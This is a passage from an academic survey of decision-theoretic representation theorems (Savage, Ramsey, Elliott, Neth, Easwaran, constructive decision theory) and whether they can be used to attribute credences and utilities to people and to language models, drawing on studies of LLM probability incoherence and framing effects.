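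Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilities is not necessarily having them. One response is that only the features common to all such representations are real. But the representations may share little except the order in which they rank propositions. We could then say that someone considers rain more likely than snow, but not that she considers it much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. If most people had to stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush's being an alien, they would immediately choose 2 + 2 = 4. They would need longer to choose between Bush's being an alien and Dick Cheney's being one. The natural explanation is that their credences are far apart in the first case and close together in the second.

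A better response is that b and Cr are two notations for the same beliefs. Similarly, we could measure length on a scale where every extra metre multiplies the number by ten. Rods of 2 and 3 metres would then measure 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply these numbers instead of adding them to find the rods' length end to end. The rods would be no different. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft replying to Zynda, treats his construction as the same kind of change, in which the scale for credences has changed and the rule has changed to compensate. On this view, the sizes of credences can still be meaningful, just as the sizes of lengths are.

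Some rival descriptions differ from the standard one in more than notation. Suppose that the woman's credence in a goal is only 0.5625, but she is so attracted to risk that she gives the better prize a weight equal to the square root of her credence, which is 0.75. She values the gamble as before. If all her credences are the squares of the standard ones and she weights them all in this way, her other preferences don't change either. This description differs from the standard one in how confident she is, and it adds an attitude to risk. The draft counts it as a different psychology, and treats some rivals that use state-dependent utilities the same way.

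Whether the disagreement matters depends on how we understand attribution. If credences are only a way of summarising preferences, both descriptions are correct, and we can use whichever is more convenient. If credences exist independently and help to cause preferences, at most one description is true. We can't tell which from her preferences, so we need some other reason to accept the rule premise.

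### Meacham and Weisberg's dilemma

Meacham and Weisberg argue that we cannot use representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are. If the link between a theorem's functions and people's minds is an empirical claim, they say, the evidence doesn't support it. Making the link true by definition would replace the notions of degree of belief and utility we were interested in with different ones.

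Psychological findings and everyday behaviour both count against the simplest empirical claim, that people satisfy the axioms and really have the credences and utilities that the theorem assigns. People reliably make Allais-type choices, and preference reversals suggest that they often violate transitivity too. Many people would also drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. We could reconcile the shopping choices with the axioms by saying that people get a special satisfaction from a bargain on groceries. But if we count every impulse and habit as part of someone's utilities, then utility is just whatever part of preference belief doesn't explain, and no behaviour could show that a person had failed to pursue what she wanted.

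A more cautious claim is that people satisfy the axioms approximately. Meacham and Weisberg reply that rival theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, are just as simple and predict people's choices better. An even weaker claim is that if people satisfied the axioms, they would have the credences and utilities in the theorem. There is no evidence for or against this, because such people would be very unlike us. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that if humans were perfect utilitarians, they would be free of bodily desires. Perhaps they would be, or perhaps they would have the same desires and the willpower to resist them.

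The other option is to define "degree of belief" as whatever probability function the theorem provides. Anyone who breaks the axioms then has no degrees of belief, which rules out most people. The definition also makes expected utility theory useless as advice, because everyone who has degrees of belief in this sense already maximises expected utility, and the theory doesn't apply to anyone else.

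Elliott accepts that current theorems fall well short of what the argument needs, but he sees no reason to think a better one is impossible. Researchers can remove the idealisations one by one, and his own theorem for agents who are often irrational is an attempt to do so. This seems a good reply to the evidence about Allais choices and intransitivity, because Meacham and Weisberg target theorems about expected utility, and the theories that predict people's choices better can have representation theorems too.

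Weaker axioms don't help with Holmes, because he satisfies even the strong ones. Elliott mentions another approach that might help, which is inference to the best explanation. If an agent's preferences come close to satisfying the axioms, perhaps the best explanation is that the agent follows the decision rule with the credences and utilities in the theorem. An observer who knew only Holmes's preferences would still be wrong about him, but it would be a strange coincidence if many agents had orderly preferences that bore no relation to their beliefs and desires. Elliott adds that his four conditions still matter, because an implausible rule or excessive restrictions would make the explanation poor.

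Meacham and Weisberg favour treating credence and utility as theoretical notions that grew out of the everyday ideas of confidence and desire, and leaving psychologists to find out how they work. Their arguments therefore count most strongly against the claim that preferences constitute credences and utilities. Preferences could still be one kind of evidence for them among several.

*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* shows how a theorem could fit this more modest role. Savage defined being more confident of one event than of another as preferring to bet on the first. We can instead treat confidence as a second basic relation alongside preference, so that Savage's definition becomes a claim about how the two are connected. That claim could be false, as it is for Holmes after his injury.

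### Easwaran's alternative

If credences don't derive from preferences, decision theory could begin with credences. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) takes probabilities and utilities as given and works out what an agent that has them ought to prefer. On the orthodox view, Easwaran says, having certain probabilities and utilities is just having preferences that match the resulting expected utilities. If someone's preferences don't match, she doesn't have those probabilities and utilities, so the mismatch can't show that she has made a mistake.

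He starts from dominance, the principle that if one act has a better outcome than another in every state, the agent should prefer it. He then adds cases in which the agent should be indifferent. In the most important of these, one act is better than the other by some amount of utility in one set of states and worse by the same amount in a second, equally probable set.

Suppose act A yields a utility of 3 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, while act C yields 1 either way. Dominance alone can't rank them, because A is better on heads and C is better on tails. A third act, B, yields 1.5 either way. A is better than B by 1.5 on heads and worse by 1.5 on tails, so the agent should be indifferent between them. Since B is better than C however the coin lands, the agent should prefer A to C. This matches the ranking by expected utility, which is 1.5 for A and 1 for C.

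Easwaran proves that steps of this kind never lead to contradictory requirements and that, given numerical probabilities and utilities, they reproduce the usual expected utility rankings. The proof uses a very large set of acts, as Savage's does, but the agent never has to consider most of them. The proof only requires that certain preferences about these acts would be right or wrong to have.

The credences themselves need a separate justification, which Easwaran bases on accuracy. James Joyce proved that, on suitable measures of distance from the truth, any incoherent credences have coherent alternatives that are closer to the truth whatever happens. One such measure is the sum of squared errors. The agent with a credence of 0.4 in heads and 0.4 in tails has errors of 0.6 and 0.4 however the coin lands, and their squares add up to 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be closer to the truth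 either way, with a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The argument doesn't rely on the agent's preferences.

Easwaran's theory concerns what agents should prefer, so it provides no method for discovering what a particular agent believes. But it does change what we can learn when an agent violates the axioms. On the orthodox view, such an agent has no credences and utilities of the kind the theorem describes, whereas on Easwaran's it may have definite ones and fail to act on them. To find out whether it does, we would have to measure its credences without assuming that it maximises expected utility.

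### Elliott's premises applied to language models

The axioms premise is easier to test on a language model than on a person. Savage's axioms cover an enormous number of comparisons, and people get tired, remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent with them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model begins each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of previous prompts. An experimenter can therefore ask it thousands of questions, each in a new conversation, without one answer influencing the next.

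Developers could train a model to satisfy the axioms. Andrews proposes a training penalty that falls to zero whenever some set of beliefs or goals would rationalise the model's behaviour. Such training would make the model satisfy the axioms, but it would weaken the inference that beliefs and desires best explain why it does. Orderly choices are strong evidence of underlying beliefs and desires when nothing else would explain the choices. If developers have rewarded a model for orderly choices, the training is a competing explanation, unless the model learned to be consistent by acquiring stable beliefs and desires.

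A harder problem is that models may have no stake in their choices. Experimenters can pay human subjects according to how their bets turn out. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model can't receive the money, and that it's unclear whether it would care about money even if it had a bank account. If it doesn't care, its choice between a sure $50 and a gamble for $100 may show which answer it considers sensible rather than how much it values dollars. In 2024, they also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to provide much evidence, but models that carry out long tasks as agents now provide much more.

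Imitation poses a special difficulty for the rule premise. Models learn from a great deal of text in which people explain and justify their decisions, so a model could produce the choices and explanations of an expected utility maximiser without weighing anything by its own credences. Freedman and Toni (2026) frame *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* around whether models merely imitate rationales or whether their choices have an underlying systematic structure.

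Researchers can test some consequences of the rule premise without looking inside the model. If a model's credence sums up everything it knows about a patient's illness, then once we know the credence, the true diagnosis should not help us predict what the model will do. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare models' probabilities and decisions on diagnosis problems with those of an ideal agent. Wilder, who worked with Yamin on such tests, reports that strong models nearly meet conditions like this on simple tasks.

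Researchers with access to a language model can also look for beliefs inside it, because they can read and alter every number in its network. Nobody could examine Holmes's brain in this way to see whether he had acquired Moriarty's beliefs. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) looked for internal patterns that distinguish true statements from false ones. When they shifted the network's activity along these patterns, the model's behaviour reliably changed. This is evidence that something belief-like helps to cause what the model does, which can't be established from its choices alone. It doesn't show that the model combines credences with utilities in the way that any particular theorem assumes.

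The same study found that the internal patterns were only moderately coherent, which bears on the form premise. This is no more of a problem for language models than for people, whose credences are also incoherent. A theorem that requires coherent credences will assign either kind of agent credences that are more coherent than its real ones.

An experimenter who applies the idealisation premise to a model has far more control than one who applies it to a person, but less idea of what to aim for. We know roughly what it is for a person to be sober, rested and attentive, and we assume that her beliefs and desires are much the same when she isn't. An experimenter can fix a model's prompt and temperature exactly, but no single prompt is the ordinary one, and it's unclear what would count as a properly functioning model. A prompt that tells the model to act as a rational investor might bring its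 choices into line with the axioms, but it might also replace the preferences that the experimenter wanted to measure.

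## A theorem for agents who are incoherent and miss implications

In 2017 Elliott published a theorem for agents he calls "frequently irrational". Their credences may be incoherent, they may miss that one proposition implies another, and they may maximise expected utility only when the gambles are very simple. Earlier theorems for agents who depart from expected utility had relaxed coherence only slightly: they replaced probabilities with more flexible numbers, but still required an agent to be at least as confident in Q as in P whenever P implies Q. The person who was unsure that 7 rows of 143 seats make 1,001 breaks even this rule.

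The new theorem keeps Ramsey's method, which uses even-odds gambles to measure utilities and then uses the utilities to measure credences. It changes which options the agent has to rank and how much logic the agent has to know.

### Outcomes, propositions and gambles

The theorem starts with a set of outcomes, which have utilities, and a set of propositions, which have credences. Outcomes are also propositions, such as "I spend the evening at a concert", and can be as vague as the agent's own thoughts. The two sets may overlap, whereas Savage keeps them apart and Jeffrey uses a single set for both. An observer must specify both sets in advance and include not-P among the propositions whenever P is one of them.

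The agent ranks the outcomes together with gambles of the form [A, P; B]. The theorem doesn't cover gambles with three or more prizes, such as those in the Allais choices. A gamble's value depends on what the agent believes it will yield, not on what it would actually yield. Elliott defines a gamble only by which prize it pairs with P and which with not-P, so [A, P; B] and [B, not-P; A] are the same gamble. This later forces the credences in P and not-P to add up to 1.

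Each prize must already include the condition for winning it. If a bet pays out on a goal in last night's football match, the prize is "there was a goal and I go to the concert". This deals with puppies that might spread disease, because the prize already specifies whether they do. Elliott's earlier theorem required the prize to logically imply the condition, so the agent needed some logical insight. In the 2017 theorem, the agent only has to take the prize A to imply the condition P.

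Elliott offers three readings of "takes to imply". The most permissive requires only that the agent believes, rightly or wrongly, that A implies P. A stricter reading requires the agent to recognise that A implies P, so the implication must hold. The strictest requires A to imply P so obviously that we could expect anyone capable of considering the matter to see it. For example, "there are dogs and cats" obviously implies "there are cats". "There are dogs" implies "there are infinitely many prime numbers", because the latter is necessarily true, but this implication is not obvious.

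An observer could apply the obviousness reading without knowing anything about the agent's mind. However, it is hard to say what counts as obvious, and a proposition may have so few obvious consequences that there are too few gambles to measure much. Elliott prefers the belief reading, which allows more gambles, but it seems to require the observer to know some of the agent's beliefs before measuring any.

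He answers that preferences can help here too. Someone who believes that P implies Q should be indifferent between P and "P and Q", and between a gamble on P and a gamble on "P and Q" with equally good prizes. If her preferences don't follow this pattern, she probably doesn't have the belief. Several hypotheses about her beliefs may pass this test. Elliott suggests choosing among them by *charity*, the principle of interpreting an agent as believing and wanting roughly what it reasonably should, which here means assuming that she is mostly right about which propositions imply which. The observer faces the same difficulty on the recognition reading, but can at least exclude every implication that doesn't hold.

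However the relation is interpreted, it has to behave somewhat like real implication. If the agent takes P to imply Q, it must treat P as equivalent to "P and Q". If it takes P and Q to be equivalent, it must treat their negations as equivalent too, and it must take whatever implies P to imply Q. Elliott suspects that people sometimes break these rules, but only the first rule is crucial to his proof.

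A few gambles make no sense as options. For example, nobody can offer us a world that both has dogs and has no dogs on condition that the number of stars in the galaxy is even. Elliott therefore excludes any gamble with a prize that could not occur under its own condition, unless the condition itself is impossible. He also assumes that the agent never mistakes something possible for something impossible, and he leaves the removal of this idealisation to later work.

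### The axioms

Axiom A1 assumes, as Elliott's earlier theorem did, that any two outcomes have equally good counterparts that can serve as prizes in an even-odds gamble. Elliott finds this plausible because someone with no interest in coin tosses will usually value an outcome equally whether we add "and the next coin lands heads" or "and the next coin lands tails". A1 also requires every proposition to have at least one gamble with prizes that differ in value, because a gamble with equally good prizes can't reveal the agent's credence in the proposition.

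The next seven axioms produce the utility scale. As in Ramsey's method, preferences between even-odds gambles show which differences in utility are larger.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | The ranking of outcomes and gambles is complete and transitive | Puts all the options in a single order |
| A3 | Even-odds gambles with equally good prizes are equally good, whichever even-odds proposition decides them and whichever way round the prizes go | Lets one even-odds gamble stand in for another |
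| A4 | Comparisons of utility differences are transitive | Puts the differences in order |
| A5 | If one difference is larger than another, some outcome lies below the top of the larger difference by exactly the smaller one, and some outcome lies above its bottom by the same amount | Allows one difference to be marked off inside another, as on a ruler |
| A6 | Only finitely many equal steps fit between two outcomes | Rules out infinitely large differences |
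| A7 | No gamble is better than its best prize | Links gambles to outcomes and keeps credences between 0 and 1 |
| A8 | Every gamble is exactly as good as some outcome or some even-odds gamble | Gives every gamble a utility |

Most of these axioms have counterparts in the classical theorems, but some are weaker. Ramsey's version of A5 implies that there is no best or worst outcome, while the version here allows both. Andrews points out that continuity axioms have no content when there are finitely many options, and the same is true of A6.

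Once we have utilities for gambles, we can use Ramsey's formula to calculate credences. Axiom A9 formalizes Ramsey's assumption about prizes by requiring the formula to give the same answer for every gamble on P whose prizes differ in value. Elliott considers this the least plausible of his axioms, because few people value gambles so consistently. A9 also brings back restricted versions of the independence axiom and Savage's sure-thing principle, two assumptions that have caused much of the trouble for the classical theorems.

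Axiom A10 requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that it believes are equivalent. If it believes P and Q are equivalent, it must also be indifferent between a gamble on P and a gamble on Q with equally good prizes. If Elliott had kept logical implication, rather than using what the agent believes about implication, the axiom would hold only for an agent that never misses a logical consequence. It would be strange to assume such an agent when measuring utilities and then represent its credences as incoherent.

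### What the theorem proves

Elliott's main result, his Theorem 3, concerns an agent whose preferences satisfy all these conditions. It states that there are a utility function and a credence function, with credences from 0 to 1, such that the agent holds one option to be at least as good as another exactly when its utility is at least as high. The utility of every gamble is

U[A, P; B] = Cr(P) × U(A and P) + Cr(not-P) × U(B and not-P)

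There is only one such credence function, and the utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. Propositions the agent takes to be equivalent have the same credence, and outcomes it takes to be equivalent have the same utility.

Savage gets a comparably unique result by considering only credence functions that obey the laws of probability. Elliott allows any assignment of real numbers to the chosen propositions, and the other features of the credences follow from the axioms. Zynda's rescaled degrees of belief, combined with his altered rule, still fit these preferences just as well.

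One law of probability survives. Suppose A is better than B and the gamble [A, P; B] has utility x. Ramsey's formula gives a credence in P of (x − U(B)) / (U(A) − U(B)). To find the credence in not-P, we write the same gamble as [B, not-P; A] and apply the formula again:

Cr(not-P) = (x − U(A)) / (U(B) − U(A)) = (U(A) − x) / (U(A) − U(B))

The two credences add up to (U(A) − U(B)) / (U(A) − U(B)), which is 1. They do so only because both ways of writing the gamble have the same utility, x.

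### More confident in P than in "P or Q"

No such link exists between P and "P or Q". In Elliott's example, an agent has three basic outcomes, which we can call Best, Middle and Worst. Best implies that P is true, and Worst implies that neither P nor Q is. The agent doesn't care how a coin lands and gives heads even odds. Its ranking is as follows.

| Utility | Options with this utility |
|---|---|
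| 1 | Best |
| 0.75 | A coin toss between Best and Middle; [Best, P; Worst] |
| 0.5 | Middle; a coin toss between Best and Worst |
| 0.25 | A coin toss between Middle and Worst; [Best, P or Q; Worst] |
| 0 | Worst |

Since Best has utility 1 and Worst has utility 0, the utility of a gamble between them is the agent's credence in the proposition that yields Best. Cr(P) is therefore 0.75 and Cr(P or Q) is 0.25, although P implies "P or Q". The agent would rather get Best if P is true than get Best if P or Q is true.

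None of the axioms forbids this. A3 to A6 concern even-odds gambles, and the coin tosses in the table satisfy them. A7 only requires the gambles on P and "P or Q" to fall between Best and Worst, and A8 is satisfied because each is as good as one of the coin tosses. A9 compares gambles on the same proposition, and here there is only one gamble for each. A10 applies to propositions that the agent takes to be equivalent, which P and "P or Q" are not. The axioms connect a proposition only to its negation. The agent's credence in a proposition depends on where it ranks the gambles on that proposition, and Elliott could have placed these two gambles at other levels without violating an axiom.

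The example is also very small, whereas Ramsey needed infinitely many outcomes. It uses six propositions and nine outcomes, counting logically equivalent outcomes as one. There are nine because each of the three basic outcomes also has a heads version and a tails version.

Elliott regards this freedom as an advantage, since ordinary people's credences are probably incoherent. If we want more structure, we can add an axiom, such as one requiring that if the agent takes P to imply Q, it likes a bet on Q at least as much as a bet on P with equally good prizes. Its credences would then respect the implications it accepts but could still ignore the ones it misses. Without such additions, the theorem is of little use for prediction. If we know that the agent's credence in P is 0.75, we can infer its credence in not-P, but we must measure its credence in "P or Q" separately.

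### When no single credence fits

In the earlier football example, one pair of prizes gave the woman a credence of 0.75 in a goal and another pair gave 0.5, so she violates A9. Elliott shows that we can drop this axiom if we assign each proposition an interval instead of a number. This is the smallest interval containing every value the formula gives for that proposition.

He illustrates this with four outcomes, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. We can give them utilities of 10, 6, 4 and 0. Suppose the agent values [A, P; B] at 8 and [C, P; D] at 1. The formula gives (8 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 1/2 for the first gamble and (1 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 1/4 for the second. If these are the only gambles on P, the interval for P runs from 1/4 to 1/2, and the interval for not-P runs from 1/2 to 3/4. Adding the gamble [A, P; D] leaves the interval for P unchanged if the agent values it a third of the way from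 D to A. If the agent values it at only 2, a fifth of the way, the interval widens to between 1/5 and 1/2.

Elliott treats this interval as a limit on the agent's credence in P. The credence itself need not cover the whole interval, as a forecaster's might when she puts the chance of rain at 25 to 50%. An agent with a precise credence of 0.4 would produce the same interval if it valued its gambles inconsistently, and an agent with a vague credence covering only the range from 0.3 to 0.4 might too. If the agent roughly maximises expected utility, its credence most likely lies somewhere inside the interval, and we need other information to say more.

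Asking about more gambles can widen the interval but never narrow it, because its endpoints are the most extreme values the agent has given. One careless answer among hundreds can move an endpoint. If an agent answers with some randomness, as language models do, the interval could end up covering most of the scale from 0 to 1.

### Gaps in the ranking

A8 is also demanding, because we shouldn't expect someone with only a vague opinion about P to find a gamble on P exactly as good as anything else. Elliott replaces A8 with the requirement that every gamble lie between two options with precise utilities. The closest options above and below the gamble then give a range for the credence, as the film and dinner did for the gamble on the match. This range is again only a limit, since the gap may reflect a vague opinion or just a lack of outcomes in between. Unlike the intervals that replace A9,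 it can shrink as we add outcomes.

If the agent cannot compare some of the outcomes themselves, its utilities become indefinite too. Elliott suggests considering every way of filling in the missing comparisons that satisfies A1 to A7. Each completed ranking gives every outcome a utility, and we represent the agent's utility for an outcome by the set of utilities that outcome gets across all the completed rankings.

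Suppose a man prefers a concert to a film and a film to housework, but can't say whether the film is better or worse than a coin toss between the concert and housework. If we set the concert's utility to 1 and housework's to 0, some ways of completing his ranking put the film's utility above 0.5 and others put it below, provided his other preferences allow both. Any credence we calculate by comparing gambles with the film also becomes less definite. If no way of filling the gaps satisfies the axioms, the method assigns him no utilities.

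### Applying the theorem to language models

Elliott wrote about people, and the application to language models that follows is not his. In some respects, his theorem suits models better than Savage's does. Gambles with two prizes fit easily into short prompts, a finite set of them can be enough, and a model can be incoherent in many ways without violating an axiom. The decision rule is also more plausible when it only has to cover a limited set of options. According to Elliott, people who violate expected utility theory in complicated choices probably come close to following it in simple ones. He adds that even the psychological theories designed to explain the violations describe people as choosing by something like a weighted average.

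GPT-5 seems to have the kind of incoherence that the theorem permits. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave the model a task on which human participants had made several kinds of error. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. But it sometimes gave "P and Q" a higher probability than P, or "P or Q" a lower probability than P. The second error, called the disjunction fallacy, is the pattern in Elliott's example.

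Other models break the one law that the theorem retains. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B about 160 texts that each called for one of three labels, with separate questions for whether the label was X and whether it was not X. The sum of the two probabilities the model stated differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. When the researchers instead used the probability that the model's first word would be "yes", the average difference was 0.293, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model leaned towards "no" on both questions. On average, the stated probabilities added up to slightly more than 1 and the first-word probabilities to much less than 1, so they can't both be the model's credences. Perhaps neither is, since Elliott's theorem infers credences from preferences between gambles, which this experiment did not test.

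One of the labels was "entailment", which means that one sentence follows from another. Qwen3.8-27B's average first-word probabilities were 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". If the model valued gambles using these numbers as credences, a gamble that pays a prize if the label is entailment would be worth 0.11 of the prize. The same gamble would be worth 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 of the prize if it were described as paying unless the label is not entailment. A sure outcome worth 0.3 of the prize would then be better than the gamble under the first description and worse under the second. No credences and utilities of the kind in the theorem can represent this, because a single gamble would need two places in the ranking. Dropping A9 doesn't help, because the intervals also depend on each gamble having one utility.

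We could instead count the two descriptions as different gambles. The formula would then measure Cr(P) and Cr(not-P) separately, and they could add up to anything. For example, the agent could have a credence of 0.4 in heads and 0.4 in tails, which Ramsey's method cannot represent. But the decision rule becomes less natural, because the weight on the second prize in a gamble on P has to be 1 − Cr(P), regardless of the agent's credence in not-P.

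How often models break this law also depends on how the experimenter asks. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, GPT-OSS-120B gave more coherent forecasts when asked about an event and its complement in one prompt rather than separately, and almost perfectly coherent forecasts when asked about all 14 events in one prompt. Random variation doesn't explain the difference, because 95% of the model's answers to the separate questions were identical in all five runs. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests a different law of probability on seven frontier models and corrects for the effects of rewording. Two models were coherent to within about two percentage points on average, but three had inconsistencies that rewording could not explain.

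These results complicate the belief reading of "takes to imply". GPT-OSS-120B appears to take account of how an event is related to its complement when the prompt includes both, but doesn't reliably do so when the prompt includes only one. Whether the model takes P to imply Q may therefore depend on the prompt. A10 has the same problem. Li and colleagues also asked whether the label was "either Y or Z", which is equivalent to "not X" given that, as every prompt stated, exactly one of the three labels applies. Qwen3.8-27B's first-word probabilities for the two wordings still differed by 0.106 on average. The probabilities from Jev, a commercial system designed to return probabilities instead of text, differed by 0.060.

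An experimenter would also have to find even-odds propositions. A coin toss is the obvious choice, but it isn't enough for the model to say that heads has a 50% chance. It must also be indifferent between getting the better prize on heads and getting it on tails. Position effects, which Buchanan and Foster found in models' choices between portfolios, could make a model look indifferent when it isn't. If a model always picks the first option and the experimenter varies the order, it will choose each gamble half the time, whatever the prizes are. One check is to improve a prize slightly in one of the gambles. A model that was indifferent should now choose that gamble in either position.

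A model that has to reply "A" or "B" will rank any two options, as a complete ordering requires, but the ranking may change with the wording. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models answered a question about voting that set individual interests against those of a group. They chose a particular option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% of the time under another that was logically equivalent. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), all seven models gave different advice when the same probability appeared as a gain than when it appeared as a loss, and the disagreement was much larger than between repeated runs of one wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports that access to cards with further information reduced the effect in most models but rarely made it negligible, and that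 in two models the effect was larger when they could see more cards.

People make this mistake too. Elliott imagines a doctor who knows that a treatment will save 750 of 1,000 patients and that 250 will die, but whose decision to use it depends on which of these descriptions she hears. He suggests that each description may make one part of the outcome more salient, so that the error is in how she represents the choice, not in her preferences. His axioms apply to outcomes as the agent represents them, so on this account she need not violate any. The same may be true of a language model, but then its choices are a poor test of the axioms, because the experimenter controls the prompt's wording but not how the model represents it, and could attribute almost any inconsistency to a misreading.

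The theorem's last major assumption is that the agent is neutral towards risk, meaning that it weights prizes only by its credences and gives no extra weight to the worse one. Such an agent can still value a second fifty dollars less than the first, because its utilities already account for that. For agents that aren't risk-neutral, Elliott would consider what they would prefer if they were. But training a model to be risk-neutral might also change its utilities.

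A model can also be averse to risk without violating the axioms. Suppose that a model gives the better prize in a coin toss a weight of only 0.4, and that its utilities for Best, Middle and Worst are 1, 0.4 and 0. The three tosses in Elliott's example are then worth 0.64 for Best and Middle, 0.4 for Best and Worst, and 0.16 for Middle and Worst. This is the same order as in the table, so the model could satisfy every axiom, and the theorem would wrongly assign Middle a utility of 0.5.

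A larger set of outcomes would reveal the mistake. Suppose the model finds one outcome as good as the toss between Best and Middle, and another as good as the toss between Middle and Worst. The theorem gives them utilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so a toss between them should be as good as Middle. But the model values this toss at 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352, which is less than its 0.4 for Middle, so it will choose Middle.

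## Weaker decision rules and choices between descriptions

Elliott's theorem still assumes that the agent values two-prize gambles by their expected utility. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) drops that assumption. Its theorem recovers precise credences from an agent's preferences between simple bets, even if the agent violates expected utility theory everywhere else.

### Credences without expected utility

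Neth uses Savage's framework of states, outcomes and acts, and Savage's idea that an agent considers one event more probable than another if it would rather bet on the first. Neth's axioms apply only to bets that pay a better prize if some event happens and a worse prize if it doesn't, such as [$100, rain; $0].

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Outcome independence | If the agent would rather bet on rain than on snow with one pair of prizes, it would do so with any pair |
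| Non-degeneracy | The agent prefers some outcome to some other outcome |
| Restricted ordering | For any fixed pair of prizes, the agent's ranking of bets is complete and transitive |
| Certain prize | A bet is never better than its better prize for certain, or worse than its worse prize for certain |
| Alternative prize | If two bets now also pay the better prize in some further event, incompatible with both original events, the preference between them stays the same |
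| Event richness | If the agent would rather bet on X than on Z, we can divide the states into finitely many events so improbable that adding any one of them to Z would not change this |

Outcome independence, non-degeneracy and event richness come from Savage. Certain prize and alternative prize replace his sure-thing principle, which applied to every act.

Neth turns these comparisons into numbers by Savage's method of comparing an event with equally probable lottery tickets, which event richness lets us divide as finely as we like. Let k(n) be the largest number of tickets, out of n, such that a bet on all of them is no better than a bet on rain. Then

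Cr(rain) = the limit of k(n)/n as n grows

Neth's theorem states that exactly one probability function agrees with all of the agent's comparisons.

Neth's method never uses utilities, so an agent's attitude to risk doesn't affect the result as long as it doesn't change how the agent ranks the bets. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in rain but is so cautious that it weights the better prize in any bet by the square of its credence that it will win that prize. An observer who knew its utilities and applied Ramsey's formula would get a credence of 0.36 in rain and 0.16 in no rain. Neth's method instead compares the bet on rain with bets on lottery tickets for the same prizes. Squaring doesn't change which credence is larger, so the agent still prefers betting on rain to betting on any 599 of 1,000 tickets, and prefers betting on any 601 tickets to betting on rain, which lets the method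 correctly find a credence of about 0.6.

An agent can satisfy these axioms and still make the usual Allais choices. It can even make plainer mistakes. In a study that Neth cites, most people chose the second of these lotteries:

- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96

The first lottery is at least as likely as the second to reach any given amount, and more likely to reach some. Neth thinks that people who get this wrong are probably using a quick rule of thumb, and that it would be odd to conclude they have no credences. His agent may also be unable to compare most options, such as a career as a doctor and a career as a rock star.

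This gives Neth an answer to the complaint that expected utility theory is useless as advice if only people who already follow it have credences. Suppose Ann would rather bet on drawing a red marble from an urn than a black one. She then has to choose between two tickets that both pay $2 if the marble is yellow, but one also pays $1 if it is red and the other pays $1 if it is black. The axioms allow Ann to choose the ticket on black, but we can tell her that this would be a mistake, because her own bets show that she considers red more probable.

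### What Neth's theorem still requires

Neth's axioms allow an agent to choose badly but require its credences to be coherent. They rule out the agent in Elliott's example, which is more confident in P than in "P or Q". The certain prize axiom implies that a bet on "Q but not P" is at least as good as getting the worse prize for certain. The alternative prize axiom preserves this ranking when we add P to the winning events on both sides, so a bet on "P or Q" is at least as good as a bet on P.

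Elliott's theorem therefore applies to agents with incoherent credences if they follow expected utility for simple gambles, whereas Neth's allows almost any decision rule but requires coherent credences. Neth remarks that Elliott's theorem can't provide a foundation for attributing probabilities, since the credences it yields need not be probabilities. This is a fair point given Neth's project, but an observer who wants to describe an agent accurately may not care whether its credences are probabilities. If GPT-5's bets matched the disjunction fallacies in its stated probabilities, Neth's theorem would not apply to it, but Elliott's still might.

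Neth's theorem also provides no utilities, because an agent that distinguishes only between "good" and "bad" can satisfy its conditions. One of those conditions, event richness, requires infinitely many states. With finitely many events, several probability functions may fit the same comparisons, or none may. The mathematicians Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that comparisons can satisfy all the other conditions without matching any probability function.

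Neth doubts that an agent needs such a rich set of events to have beliefs. He suggests that comparisons of probability are psychologically real and that numerical probabilities are a device for describing them. On this view, a rich set of events is needed only to measure beliefs precisely.

### Options as programs

Savage and Neth have the observer list the outcomes of each act, but the agent may understand its options differently. An experimenter who translates a written problem into states and outcomes is therefore jointly testing whether the agent maximises expected utility and whether it interprets the problem as the experimenter does.

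Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start from the descriptions instead. An option is a small computer program built from *tests*, which are statements such as "the economy will be strong next year", and basic choices, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM". If t is a test and a and b are options, then "if t then a else b" is an option too. The agent also has a *theory*, a set of tests that it takes to be true whatever happens.

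Blume and colleagues apply this framework to an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years, while the figures for radiation are 100, 77 and 22. In this group, 18% preferred radiation. Another group read the same figures as numbers of deaths, and 44% preferred radiation. The framework treats "34 are alive" and "66 are dead" as separate tests, so a person whose theory doesn't connect them can prefer surgery under one description and radiation under the other without violating any axiom.

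The main axiom is *cancellation*. Take the basic choices "tea" and "coffee" and the test "it is raining", and compare two lists of options:

- "tea" and "coffee"
- "if it is raining then tea else coffee" and "if it is raining then coffee else tea"

Each list yields one tea and one coffee whether or not it rains, so the agent can't consistently prefer both items in one list to their counterparts in the other. If tea is at least as good as the first program, then the second program must be at least as good as coffee. The axiom extends this requirement to lists of any length. It implies that preferences are transitive and that outcomes shared by two options don't affect the choice between them.

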